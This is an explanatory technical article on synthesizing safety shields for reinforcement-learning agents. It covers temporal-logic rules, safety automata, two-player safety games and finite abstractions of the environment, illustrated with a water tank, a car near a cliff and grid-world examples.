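# Synthesizing safety shields for learning agents by solving a game against a model of the environment

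## What a shield is and why a learning agent might need one

A shield is a component that stops a learning agent from taking any action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. Engineers compute it before the agent starts to learn, using the rule, written in a formal language, and a simplified model of the agent's environment. At run time, the shield either limits the actions the agent can choose from or corrects the agent's choice before it reaches the environment. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. Such proofs are rare in reinforcement learning, the field that studies these agents.

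### The learning loop and the trouble with penalties

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many steps the agent adjusts its policy, the mapping from states to actions, to collect more reward.

The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set $S$ of states with one initial state, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. The number $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone and not on the path that led there. The agent tries to maximise the expected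 value of the return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the start the agent knows neither $P$ nor $R$. It has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

Penalizing unsafe actions with a negative reward helps an agent learn to avoid them, but it cannot protect the agent while it explores, because the penalty comes after the accident. An agent that knows nothing about lava has to fall in to learn to avoid it, usually more than once. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents on a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. The unshielded agents' reward settled at a reasonable level, but they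 kept falling in throughout training.

After training, an agent that maximises expected return may still take unsafe actions, because it will risk a penalty whenever the extra reward outweighs the expected penalty. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward $g$ and causes an accident with probability $p$, and an accident carries a penalty $c$. Taking the shortcut increases expected return whenever $pc < g$, so under any finite penalty the agent will still accept accident probabilities below $g/c$.

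Designers can raise $c$, and this works better than the argument might suggest. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested penalty-trained agents on two simulated tasks: keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop under a ceiling. With a low penalty, the agents stayed safe in 1.8% of the lane-keeping episodes and 47.3% of the quadrotor ones. With a high penalty, the figures were 100% and 99.9%, which would be enough for many applications. But the 100% was measured over ten thousand episodes and doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe. The high-penalty agent's caution also made it less accurate, with a typical sideways tracking error of 1.11 metres, against 0.53 for the low-penalty agent. A method with a built-in guarantee, which the paper also proposes, reached 0.53 metres with no violations, so most of the extra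 caution was unnecessary.

Other experiments support this. In *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark in which agents see the world through a camera, agents trained with penalties under hard constraints became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) explains that heavy penalties early in training can trap an agent in a poor policy, because it stops visiting risky regions that also hold high rewards. Adjusting the penalty weight automatically during training does not guarantee safety. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent trained this way had a hard-violation rate of up to 35.4% on a quadrotor task, while a hard run-time override eliminated hard violations on the same task.

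How well a penalty works also depends heavily on the task. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used eight simulated robot tasks to test an agent that simply subtracts safety costs from its reward. The agent stayed within its cost limit on seven tasks at the easiest difficulty level and on two at the hardest. The limit applied to average cost, which makes it much looser than a rule that the agent must never break.

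*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides approaches to safety into three groups: engineering the reward, adding a separate cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. Shields belong to the third group.

### Why the shield has to look ahead

For most rules of interest, stepping in at the moment the agent breaks the rule is too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why with a car heading for a cliff.

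Suppose a car is travelling towards a cliff at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs $30^2/(2 \cdot 6) = 75$ metres to stop. Forty metres from the edge, it is still on solid ground and has broken no rule, but the driver can no longer keep it from going over. A monitor that waits until the car reaches the edge is too late to prevent the accident. It has to intervene at least 75 metres before the edge.

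A shield therefore has to keep the agent out of the unsafe states and out of every state from which an unsafe state is unavoidable. It blocks an action if no later actions could guarantee safety. It should block nothing else, since a shield that never let a car move would be safe but useless. This second demand is called minimal interference. The classical construction meets both demands. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe the second as meaning that an agent that already obeys the rule never has its actions blocked. They also attach the condition that matters most in practice, that the actions are safe within the assumed model.

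### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a small example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and none when closed. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, depending on how much hot water people use. Each second, the level therefore changes by 0 to +2 litres with the valve open and by −1 to 0 litres with it closed.

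The agent decides each second whether the valve is open or closed, and its task is to save energy. A heater keeps the water warm, and the energy it uses depends on the water level in a way the agent is not told and must learn. The safety rule requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears it out.

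Each part is easy to obey alone, but together they create the same problem as the cliff. Suppose the valve has just opened with 97 litres in the tank, the inflow is at its maximum and nobody is using water. A second later the level is 99. Closing the valve now breaks the three-second rule, and leaving it open brings the level to 101. The mistake was opening the valve at 97 litres, when no rule was close to being broken. The construction automatically works out the highest level at which opening the valve is safe.

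### Traces, labels and four operators

To state such rules precisely one needs a record of what happens. An agent and its environment together produce a sequence of states and actions, $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 s_2 a_2 \dots$ The shield does not need everything in it. A function $f$ assigns to each state $s$ a label $f(s)$ from a finite set $L$, and the label is all that the shield observes of the state. The sequence of labels and actions,

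$$(f(s_0),a_0)\,(f(s_1),a_1)\,(f(s_2),a_2)\dots,$$

is the trace. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues use three labels: level below 1 litre, level from 1 to 99, and level above 99. The heater's energy use does not appear, since it has no bearing on safety. In another of their experiments a simulated car drives around a block. The learning agent receives the car's position and heading, while the shield receives only which side of the car, if any, is within 60 pixels of a wall.

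Linear temporal logic is a language for describing traces. Its formulas combine statements that are true or false at a single step, such as "the valve is open", using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", along with operators that refer to time, four of which matter here. A formula applies to the first step of the trace unless a time operator shifts it to later steps.

- $X\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the following step. $X\,\text{open}$ means that the valve is open one second from now.
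- $G\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds at this step and every later one. $G(\text{level} < 100)$ means that the tank never fills up.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step, with no deadline. $F(\text{level} > 50)$ means that the tank is more than half full at some point.
- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that. $\text{close}\;U\;(\text{level} < 20)$ means that the valve stays closed until the level drops below 20 litres, and that the level does drop that far.

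Operators nest. $G(\text{open} \lor X\,\text{open})$ requires that at every step the valve is open either now or one second later, so it is never closed for two seconds running. The whole rule for the tank takes four clauses:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\text{level} < 100)\\
\land\;& G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \to (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
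\land\;& G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \to (XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line covers running dry and overflowing. The second requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for two more seconds, three in all. The last line applies the same rule to opening the valve.

All four clauses are safety properties, which means that every violation is already visible in some finite beginning of the trace. If the level hits 100 litres at second 40, the first 41 steps already violate the requirement, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. By contrast, no finite beginning violates $F(\text{level} > 50)$, because the tank may still fill up later, however long it has stayed half empty. Such requirements are liveness properties, and the classical shield does not enforce them.

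### From rule to shield

To build a shield, an algorithm translates the temporal-logic rule into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace step by step and leaves its safe states exactly when the rule has been broken. An engineer describes what is known about the environment as a second finite-state machine, the abstraction, which must allow every trace the real environment can produce but does not include probabilities. Together, the two machines define a two-player game. The environment picks the next label, the agent picks the next action, and the agent wins if play stays in safe states forever. Solving the game yields the winning region $W$, the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does within the abstraction. In each state, the shield permits exactly the actions guaranteed to keep play inside $W$. Alshiekh and colleagues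 synthesized the water tank shield in less than a second on a desktop computer.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of using a separate component to watch a system and forbid some of its steps is about three decades older than shields for learning agents. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that jump from state to state as events occur, such as production lines. They described both the system and the desired behaviour as formal languages, that is, sets of event sequences. A supervisor can prevent some events, called controllable events, but not the rest. A supervisor that forbids every controllable event would often satisfy the specification but be useless, so the goal is to find the one that forbids as little as possible while still satisfying it. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event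 systems*, recall that the reception of this work ranged "from indifference to hostility". Computer scientists found the machinery trivial, one referee wrote that finite automata had no place in control engineering, and the main paper was accepted only at the third journal.

This use of the word "shield" comes from hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) deals with circuits too complex to verify in full. It proposes attaching a small extra circuit that enforces a few critical properties and leaves the rest of the output alone. In the paper's example, the shield ensures that a traffic-light controller, however complex, never gives two crossing roads a green light at the same time. Some earlier enforcement methods halted a program when it broke a rule, and others delayed its actions until they were known to be safe. A circuit can do neither, so the shield had to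 output a corrected value in the same time step. Bloem and colleagues obtained such shields by solving safety games.

Two years later Alshiekh and colleagues, a group that included Bloem and Könighofer, replaced the circuit with a learning agent. Their main addition was an abstraction of the environment. A shield can prevent two green lights without a model of traffic, but it can't enforce a rule about water levels without some model of how the valve affects them. Besides the tank and the car, they tested their shields on grid worlds and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and on the tank they found the best policy in much less time. On one grid, an unshielded agent trained with large penalties never reached the reward that the others did.

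Shields have been adopted more slowly since then than those results might suggest. Pranger and Könighofer blame the labour of building the model and a lack of tools that fit into ordinary reinforcement-learning software, which their own library is meant to supply. Building the model is the harder obstacle to overcome, because existing methods typically assume that the safety-relevant behaviour of the environment is known, and according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it seldom is in practice.

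## Turning a temporal-logic rule into a safety automaton

A safety automaton tracks the parts of the past that are relevant to a rule. It has a finite set $Q$ of states, an initial state $q_0$, a set $F \subseteq Q$ of safe states and a transition function $\delta$. At each step it reads one letter of the trace, the pair $(l,a)$ of the current label and action, and moves from its current state $q$ to $\delta(q,(l,a))$. It needs only one unsafe state, an error state that it can never leave.

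The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that each pair of state and letter leads to exactly one next state. The shield needs to know which state the automaton is in to decide, every second, which actions to allow.

### Bad prefixes and the safety fragment

Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, use the term bad prefix for a finite trace that violates the rule no matter how it continues. Every trace that violates a safety property begins with a bad prefix. For example, if a valve must always stay in its initial setting, "open, closed" is a bad prefix.

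A bad prefix must violate the rule however it continues, even in ways that are physically impossible. When the water tank holds 99 litres and the valve has just opened, the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. But the trace so far is not a bad prefix, because the rule alone allows the level to stay at 99 forever. Only the abstraction restricts how the water level can change.

Often the form of a formula shows that it is a safety property. First push every negation inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic statement, so that $\neg G\varphi$ becomes $F\neg\varphi$ and $\neg X\varphi$ becomes $X\neg\varphi$. If the result contains neither $F$ nor $U$, the formula is a safety property. It may contain "and", "or", $X$, $G$ and the weak until $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, under which $\varphi$ must hold until $\psi$ does, or forever if $\psi$ never does. Arteche and Hermo (2021),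 in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, give the grammar of this syntactic safety fragment and note that it can express every safety property that linear temporal logic can. The tank's valve rule belongs to it. Without "if … then", the clause about closing the valve requires at every step

$$\neg\text{open} \;\lor\; X\,\neg\text{close} \;\lor\; (XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}).$$

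Many safety properties fail this test as written. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) classified a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns and found that 37 are safety properties, but only 11 of those have the required form.

A general procedure, which Kupferman and Vardi credit to earlier work by Sistla, decides whether a formula is a safety property. It first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton on infinite traces, which may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. It then deletes every state from which the automaton accepts no trace and makes all remaining states accepting. The modified automaton accepts exactly the traces that have no bad prefix, and the formula is a safety property if and only if all of these traces satisfy it. For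 example, $F(\text{level} > 50)$ is not a safety property. The trace of a tank that stays half empty forever violates it, but the modified automaton accepts this trace because the level could still rise above 50 after any finite prefix.

The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but the running time may grow exponentially. In practice, when Duret-Lutz and colleagues ran a related classifier on 959 specifications from a synthesis competition, it failed on 296 of them because of the 60-second limit or other errors.

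### The valve rule, state by state

One way to build the automaton is to let each state stand for a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy, with "false" as the error state. When the automaton reads a letter, it replaces each statement about the present with "true" or "false" and removes one $X$ from each statement about the next step. A formula $G\varphi$ becomes the conjunction of $G\varphi$ and whatever remains of $\varphi$, since the rule continues to apply. The construction merges propositionally equivalent formulas, which keeps the number of states finite.

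Let $V$ stand for the two clauses of the valve rule. Suppose the first action is "open". The clause about closing then requires that if the valve closes next, it must stay closed for two more seconds. If it does close, the remaining requirement is $V \land \text{close} \land X\,\text{close}$. Another second of "close" reduces this to $V \land \text{close}$. Continuing in this way gives seven safe states.

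| State | Situation | Required in addition to $V$ | After "open" | After "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no action yet | nothing | O | C |
| O | open, free to close | $\text{close} \to (X\,\text{close} \land XX\,\text{close})$ | O | C1 |
| C1 | closed for one second | $\text{close} \land X\,\text{close}$ | error | C2 |
| C2 | closed for two seconds | $\text{close}$ | error | C |
| C | closed, free to open | $\text{open} \to (X\,\text{open} \land XX\,\text{open})$ | O1 | C |
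| O1 | open for one second | $\text{open} \land X\,\text{open}$ | O2 | error |
| O2 | open for two seconds | $\text{open}$ | O | error |

The actions "open, close, close, open" take the automaton through O, C1 and C2 to the error state, because the valve has stayed closed for only two seconds.

The tank's two water-level rules add no states. They only add a test to every row, which leads to the error state if the level is too low or too high. The test is slightly stricter than the formula because the lowest label covers every level below 1 litre. An automaton that reads only labels cannot distinguish half a litre from an empty tank, so to be safe it has to treat both as violations.

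### Rules with and without memory

An invariant is a rule that every step has to satisfy on its own, such as "the robot must not crash into a wall". Its automaton has one safe state and the error state, because earlier steps don't affect what is allowed now.

The traffic-light controller of Bloem and colleagues has rules of both kinds. Two are invariants: the highway and the farm road must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A truth table is enough to enforce these. A third rule requires a moment when both lights are red before green passes from one road to the other. Whether the farm road may have green now depends on what the lights were one step earlier, so the automaton needs three safe states: highway green, farm road green and both red.

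In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. If $b$ means that the robot is on a bomb, the rule is

$$G(\neg b \lor X\neg b \lor XX\neg b).$$

The automaton counts consecutive steps on a bomb, starting in state 0. Reading $b$ moves it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 to the error state, while reading $\neg b$ returns it from any safe state to 0. A limit of $k$ steps needs $k+1$ safe states. The robot must also avoid walls, but the automaton still has three safe states when that invariant is added.

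### Replacing "eventually" by a deadline

A requirement that something happen eventually becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. Arteche and Hermo write "within $d$ steps" as a chain of alternatives that uses only $X$:

$$F_{\le d}\,\varphi \;=\; \varphi \lor X\varphi \lor XX\varphi \lor \dots \lor X^d\varphi.$$

The formula $F_{\le d}\,\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold at some step from 0 to $d$, so a trace in which $\varphi$ has failed at all of these steps is a bad prefix. To enforce the formula once, the automaton needs $d+1$ safe states to count the failures so far, from 0 to $d$, and one more for success. A deadline of 60 seconds therefore needs 62 safe states at one step per second, and 602 at ten steps per second.

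A recurring deadline needs no more states than a one-time deadline if one response settles all earlier requests. Suppose a robot must reach a charger within $d$ steps whenever its battery is low. The automaton only needs to count steps since the oldest unanswered request, so $d+1$ safe states are enough. If several such rules need separate responses, their state counts multiply, so three rules with $d = 60$ need $61^3 = 226{,}981$ states. The number of states grows much faster with $d$ if every request needs its own response. For example, if an alarm must sound exactly $d$ steps after each fault, the automaton has to record which of the last $d$ steps had a fault, which takes $2^d$ states. For $d = 20$ that is more than a million states, from a formula with about twenty operators. The discussion of recovery after errors gives measured synthesis times for rules with deadlines.

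A deadline is also a stronger requirement than "eventually", and perhaps one that no agent can guarantee to meet. With the tank's valve open, people may use one litre per second while only one litre per second flows in, so a half-empty tank may never fill past 50 litres. A rule that the valve must open within 60 seconds is easier to enforce because the agent controls the valve.

### How large the automaton can become

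The alarm rule causes a single exponential blow-up in the number of states, but Kupferman and Vardi prove that the worst case is doubly exponential. For a safety formula of length $n$, an automaton that recognises all bad prefixes needs at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states, and some formulas require at least $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$.

The lower bound on the automaton's size comes from a rule about codes. A trace contains a series of $m$-bit codes, then a marker, then one more code, which must differ from all the earlier ones. A formula can express this rule by comparing codes bit by bit, and its length grows only as $m^2$. But when the marker appears, a deterministic automaton's state must record which of the $2^m$ possible codes have already occurred. There are $2^{2^m}$ possible sets of codes, or about 4.3 billion when each code has five bits.

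A nondeterministic automaton that looks for violations can be much smaller, because it can guess which earlier code will be repeated and store only that one. However, it misses some bad prefixes. If all $2^m$ codes have already occurred, the marker itself completes a bad prefix, since any code that follows must be a repetition. The automaton reports the violation only after reading the repeated code.

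Kupferman and Vardi make this difference precise with the notion of an informative prefix, a bad prefix that contains the full explanation of the violation. Each step has a set of subformulas of the negated rule, and the first set contains the whole negation. The current letter must confirm each formula in a set, or the formula's remaining obligations go into the next set. The set after the last step must be empty. For example, if the rule is $Gp$, its negation is $F\neg p$. For a trace in which $p$ holds and then fails, the sets are $\{F\neg p\}$, $\{F\neg p, \neg p\}$ and $\emptyset$, so the prefix is informative. The formula $G(p \lor (Xq \land X\neg q))$ means the same as $Gp$, because $q$ cannot be both true and false at the next step. A single step without $p$ is already a bad prefix for this formula, but an informative prefix must include one more step to show that $Xq \land X\neg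 q$ also fails.

Safety formulas therefore fall into three classes. A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative. It is accidentally safe if some are not, but every violating trace still has an informative bad prefix. It is pathologically safe if some violating trace has no informative bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi regard pathological formulas as needlessly complicated and suggest telling the user so. Formulas in the syntactic safety fragment are never pathological.

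Every formula that isn't pathological has a nondeterministic automaton of singly exponential size that accepts at least one bad prefix of each violating trace. Kupferman and Lampert's *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* later extended this bound to all safety formulas.

That helps verification a lot, because verification can use a nondeterministic automaton. It helps shields less, because making the automaton deterministic can bring back the second exponential. Late detection does not harm a shield, because every continuation of a bad prefix eventually reaches the error state, and solving the game reveals this in advance.

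### Rules about the past and hand-written automata

Engineers can avoid much of the cost by writing rules that look backwards. The operator $Y$ ("yesterday") means that something held one step ago, and $\tilde{Y}$ means the same except that it counts as true at the first step. With these, the rule that a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds becomes a condition for opening it:

$$G\big((\text{open} \land Y\,\text{close}) \to (\tilde{Y}\tilde{Y}\,\text{close} \land \tilde{Y}\tilde{Y}\tilde{Y}\,\text{close})\big).$$

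The valve may open only if it has been closed for the last three seconds, or since the start.

Formulas that refer only to the past and present are easier to turn into automata because their truth can be updated at each step. For example, "there was once a fault" is true now if there is a fault now or if the statement was true a step ago. The automaton therefore needs only one bit for each subformula, which gives at most about $2^n$ states for a formula of length $n$, and it is deterministic from the outset. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024), in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, recall that formulas of the form "always $\alpha$", where $\alpha$ refers only to the past and present, express exactly the same properties as the syntactic safety fragment. They prove that the past form can be exponentially shorter. It is not known whether the safety fragment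 can ever be exponentially shorter than the past form.

This advantage mainly helps engineers who write their rules with past operators from the start. Converting an existing formula to past operators can be computationally demanding. For the closely related logic of finite traces, the best known upper bound for this conversion is triply exponential. Tool support has also focused on future operators, although *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) provides translations for formulas with past operators.

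An engineer can also skip the formula and draw the automaton directly, since the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues takes an automaton as its input. For a counter like the one for bombs, this is hardly more work than writing the formula, and the automaton has only the states the rule needs. However, a missing or misdirected transition is easy to overlook, so it helps to write the formula as well and check that the two agree.

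### Current translation tools

The worst case is a poor guide to typical rules, and the tools for translating typical rules have improved considerably. Since version 2.15, Spot, a library for temporal logic and automata, has translated formulas in the safety fragment directly into the smallest possible deterministic automaton. It uses the step-by-step construction applied to the valve above, and stores transitions in decision diagrams that share their common parts. Duret-Lutz and colleagues tested it on 494 formulas from the literature, which were safety formulas, negations of safety formulas or combinations of these, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The new version was clearly faster than its predecessor. Minimizing the automaton added almost nothing to the running time, so users have little reason to accept a larger one.

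The gain was even greater on 108 competition specifications when Spot solved the resulting game on the decision diagrams, without first writing out the automaton. Only 48 of the specifications were pure safety formulas, so this result is indirect evidence about shields.

*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) extends minimization to arbitrary formulas by translating them into a logic built on finite traces. All intermediate automata can then be minimized, which can greatly speed up synthesis, but the worst case remains doubly exponential.

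### What the formula leaves out

None of these tools can check whether the formula expresses what the engineer intended. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the valve rule in words as applying whenever the inflow is switched on or off. Their formula detects a switch only by comparing two steps of the trace, so it doesn't restrict the first setting. If the valve was closed before the agent took over, the agent can open it at the first step and close it a second later, and the automaton will move from Start to O to C1 without registering a violation. If the valve is known to have been closed for some time, starting the automaton in state C fixes the problem and requires one fewer state.

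The bomb rule has similar gaps. If a robot arrives on a bomb and waits there for two more steps, the trace shows it on a bomb for three consecutive steps, and the automaton counts this as a violation. Someone who reads "stay" as "remain after arriving" would count only two steps and find no violation. Moving to a neighbouring bomb does not reset the automaton's count, because the label records only that the robot is on some bomb. A robot that alternates between two steps on a bomb and one step off it never breaks the rule, even though it spends two thirds of its time on bombs, so the rule fails if its purpose was to limit total exposure.

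*Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026) describes a web application that can help find such differences. It compares two formulas and, if they differ, displays a trace that satisfies only one of them. For the two ways of counting steps on a bomb, it could return a trace in which the robot is on a bomb for exactly three steps, and the engineer could then decide whether to allow that. The comparison only helps if the engineer has already thought of both readings.

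## Building a finite model that covers everything the environment can do

The abstraction describes how the environment behaves, for example how far the tank's water can rise in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues define it as a second deterministic automaton, which reads the same letters as the safety automaton and has its own set $Q_M$ of states, transition function $\delta_M$ and set $F_M \subseteq Q_M$ of safe states.

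The abstraction is sound if, for every sequence of states and actions $s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots$ that the real decision process can produce, the automaton stays in $F_M$ forever when it reads the trace $(f(s_0),a_0)\,(f(s_1),a_1)\dots$. If it ever leaves $F_M$, the environment has done something the engineer thought impossible, and the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An automaton with one safe state that it never leaves accepts every trace, so it is a sound abstraction of any environment. But it is useless, because even an almost empty tank can overflow within a second in this model, so no action is safe. It is harder to exclude as many impossible traces as possible without excluding any that can occur.

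### What the model can leave out

The abstraction has no probabilities because a rule that must never fail makes no use of them. If an action can lead to an overflow, it breaks the guarantee whether the chance is one half or one in a million. So the abstraction replaces the distribution $P(s,a,\cdot)$ by the set of next states that it makes possible,

$$\{s' \mid P(s,a,s') > 0\}.$$

This makes the model much easier to obtain. An engineer who knows that people draw at most one litre per second does not need to know how often they shower, and the same model covers every household within that limit. But the shield must guard against the worst sequence of events the model allows, however unlikely, so it can be overly cautious.

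An engineer can also leave out any feature of the environment that the rule does not mention and that does not affect the features it does mention. The energy use of the tank's heater is one such feature. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, a cart that has to balance a pole. The rule limits the pole's angle, which depends only on its earlier values, its rate of change and the force on the cart. The shield can therefore ignore the cart's position and speed, although the learning agent needs both.

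Omitting features that affect safety takes more care. The number of people at home affects the tank's outflow, so the abstraction can omit it only because it allows every outflow those people could cause. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that instead fixes each omitted variable at one default value. The paper warns that a careless omission can make the shield unsound, and advises users to omit only variables that always have the same value when the agent acts or that merely track performance.

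### The water tank's abstraction

Three labels (below 1 litre, 1 to 99, above 99) are enough to check the tank's rule, but they are a poor basis for the abstraction because an automaton that reads only these labels cannot track the level within the middle range. Even from a known starting level, the range of possible levels widens every second, until opening the valve might overflow the tank and closing it might drain it.

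A simpler label is the level in whole litres, rounded down, from 0 to 100. Label $l$ means that the level is at least $l$ and less than $l+1$. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres in a second and ends up in $[l, l+3)$, so the next label is $l$, $l+1$ or $l+2$. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre and ends up in $[l-1, l+1)$, so the next label is $l-1$ or $l$. The model omits labels below 0 or above 100.

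The automaton only has to record which labels may come next. After reading $(l,\text{open})$ it is in state $O_l$, and after $(l,\text{close})$ it is in state $C_l$. If the next label is allowed, the automaton moves to the $O$ or $C$ state for that label, depending on the action. Any other label sends it to an unsafe state, which it never leaves. Including the unsafe state and a start state that accepts every label, the automaton has $2 \cdot 101 + 2 = 204$ states.

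For example, the letters (97, open), (99, open) and (99, close) take the automaton through $O_{97}$ and $O_{99}$ to $C_{99}$. If the next label is 100, the automaton enters the unsafe state, because the level cannot rise while the valve is closed. A leaking valve or a faulty gauge could produce such a trace.

The automaton is deterministic even though the water level is not, because the environment picks the label, and the current state, label and action together determine the next state.

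### Cutting a continuous state space into cells

Rounding to whole litres divides a continuous range into a hundred cells, each one litre wide. Engineers treat environments with several continuous quantities in the same way. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, set out the general method. Let $F(x,a)$ be the set of states that can follow state $x$ under action $a$, with every possible disturbance included. The attainable set of a cell $C$ contains everything that can follow from any point in it:

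$$F(C,a) = \bigcup_{x \in C} F(x,a).$$

The model has a transition from cell $C$ under action $a$ to every cell that overlaps the attainable set, which contains all the states the environment can reach from $C$ under $a$. For complicated dynamics we can't compute this set exactly, but we can use any set that contains it, since the extra states can only add transitions. A cell counts as safe only if all its points are safe.

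Suppose an engineer divides the tank into cells of 10 litres. From the cell $[50,60)$, opening the valve leads to a level in $[50,62)$, which overlaps the cells $[50,60)$ and $[60,70)$. Closing it leads to a level in $[49,60)$, which overlaps $[40,50)$ and $[50,60)$. The bottom cell $[0,10)$ includes level 0, where the tank is empty, so the whole cell counts as unsafe.

### Relations that carry safety over to the real system

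A shield computed for the cells must also work on the real system. The traditional condition for this kind of transfer is an alternating simulation relation. Reissig and colleagues state it as follows. Let $F_1$ describe the real system and $F_2$ the model, and let $H(x)$ be the set of model states linked to the real state $x$. Every real state has at least one. For each linked pair $x_1$, $x_2$ and each action $u_2$ of the model, the real system must have an action $u_1$ such that

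$$H(x_1') \cap F_2(x_2,u_2) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } x_1' \in F_1(x_1,u_1).$$

Whatever the real system does after $u_1$, the model can do something that matches it after $u_2$.

This condition is too weak for a shield that observes only cells, because $u_1$ may differ from $u_2$ and may depend on the exact state. Reissig and colleagues give an example with two real states that share one model state. Only action 0 leads onward from the first, and only action 1 from the second. The model contains an onward step under action 0, and the condition holds because each real state has some action that leads onward. But a controller that observes only the model state cannot determine which action to take.

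Feedback refinement relations, which Reissig and colleagues introduce, close this gap. For every linked pair, each action $u$ available in the model must also be available in the real state, and

$$H(F_1(x_1,u)) \subseteq F_2(x_2,u).$$

The action is now the same on both sides, and the model must allow every model state linked to the outcome, whereas alternating simulation requires only one. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states the definition in this form and describes it as a special case of alternating simulation. On a grid, each real state lies in exactly one cell, so $H$ is an ordinary function, and the inclusion requires a transition to every cell that the attainable set touches.

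Safety carries over from the model to the real system by induction. Suppose the real state lies in the cell the shield has recorded, and the agent takes an action the shield permits. The cell of the next real state is among the model's successors, and the shield permits the action only if all of those successors are acceptable. The real system therefore never leaves the safe cells, which contain only safe states. Reissig and colleagues prove the result for any requirement on traces, not only safety properties. They also prove a converse. If every controller that works on the model must also work on the real system using only the cells as state information, then the relation between the system and the model must be a feedback refinement relation.

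### Behaviours that exist only in the model

A grid discards the water level's position within its cell at every step. With 10-litre cells and a closed valve, the model allows the level to move from $[50,60)$ to $[40,50)$ in one second and to $[30,40)$ in the next. In the model, the tank can drain from $[90,100)$ to the bottom cell in nine seconds, whereas the real tank would need more than 80. Such behaviour is called spurious because each transition is possible from some water level, but the real tank cannot make them all in consecutive seconds. The first transition ends just below 50 litres, and the second has to start just above 40.

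The shield has to treat spurious behaviours as real. After closing, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which the real tank loses at most 3 litres. In the model, the level can drop by three cells in that time, so the shield forbids closing an open valve when the level is below 40 litres. With 25-litre cells, no shield exists. Only three cells are safe, and any switch of the valve might carry the level across three cells and out of the safe range. Leaving the valve as it is can also fail, because the level may drift out one cell at a time.

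Imprecise sensors can have the same effect. Suppose the tank's gauge may be one label too high or too low, and the model's states are the readings. If the reading is $r$, the true label is between $r-1$ and $r+1$. After a second with the valve closed, the true label is between $r-2$ and $r+1$, and the next reading is between $r-3$ and $r+2$. A sound model has to allow all of these readings, so it allows the reading to climb by two every second even when no water flows in. The solution is an automaton with more memory, whose states record the range of levels consistent with all the readings so far.

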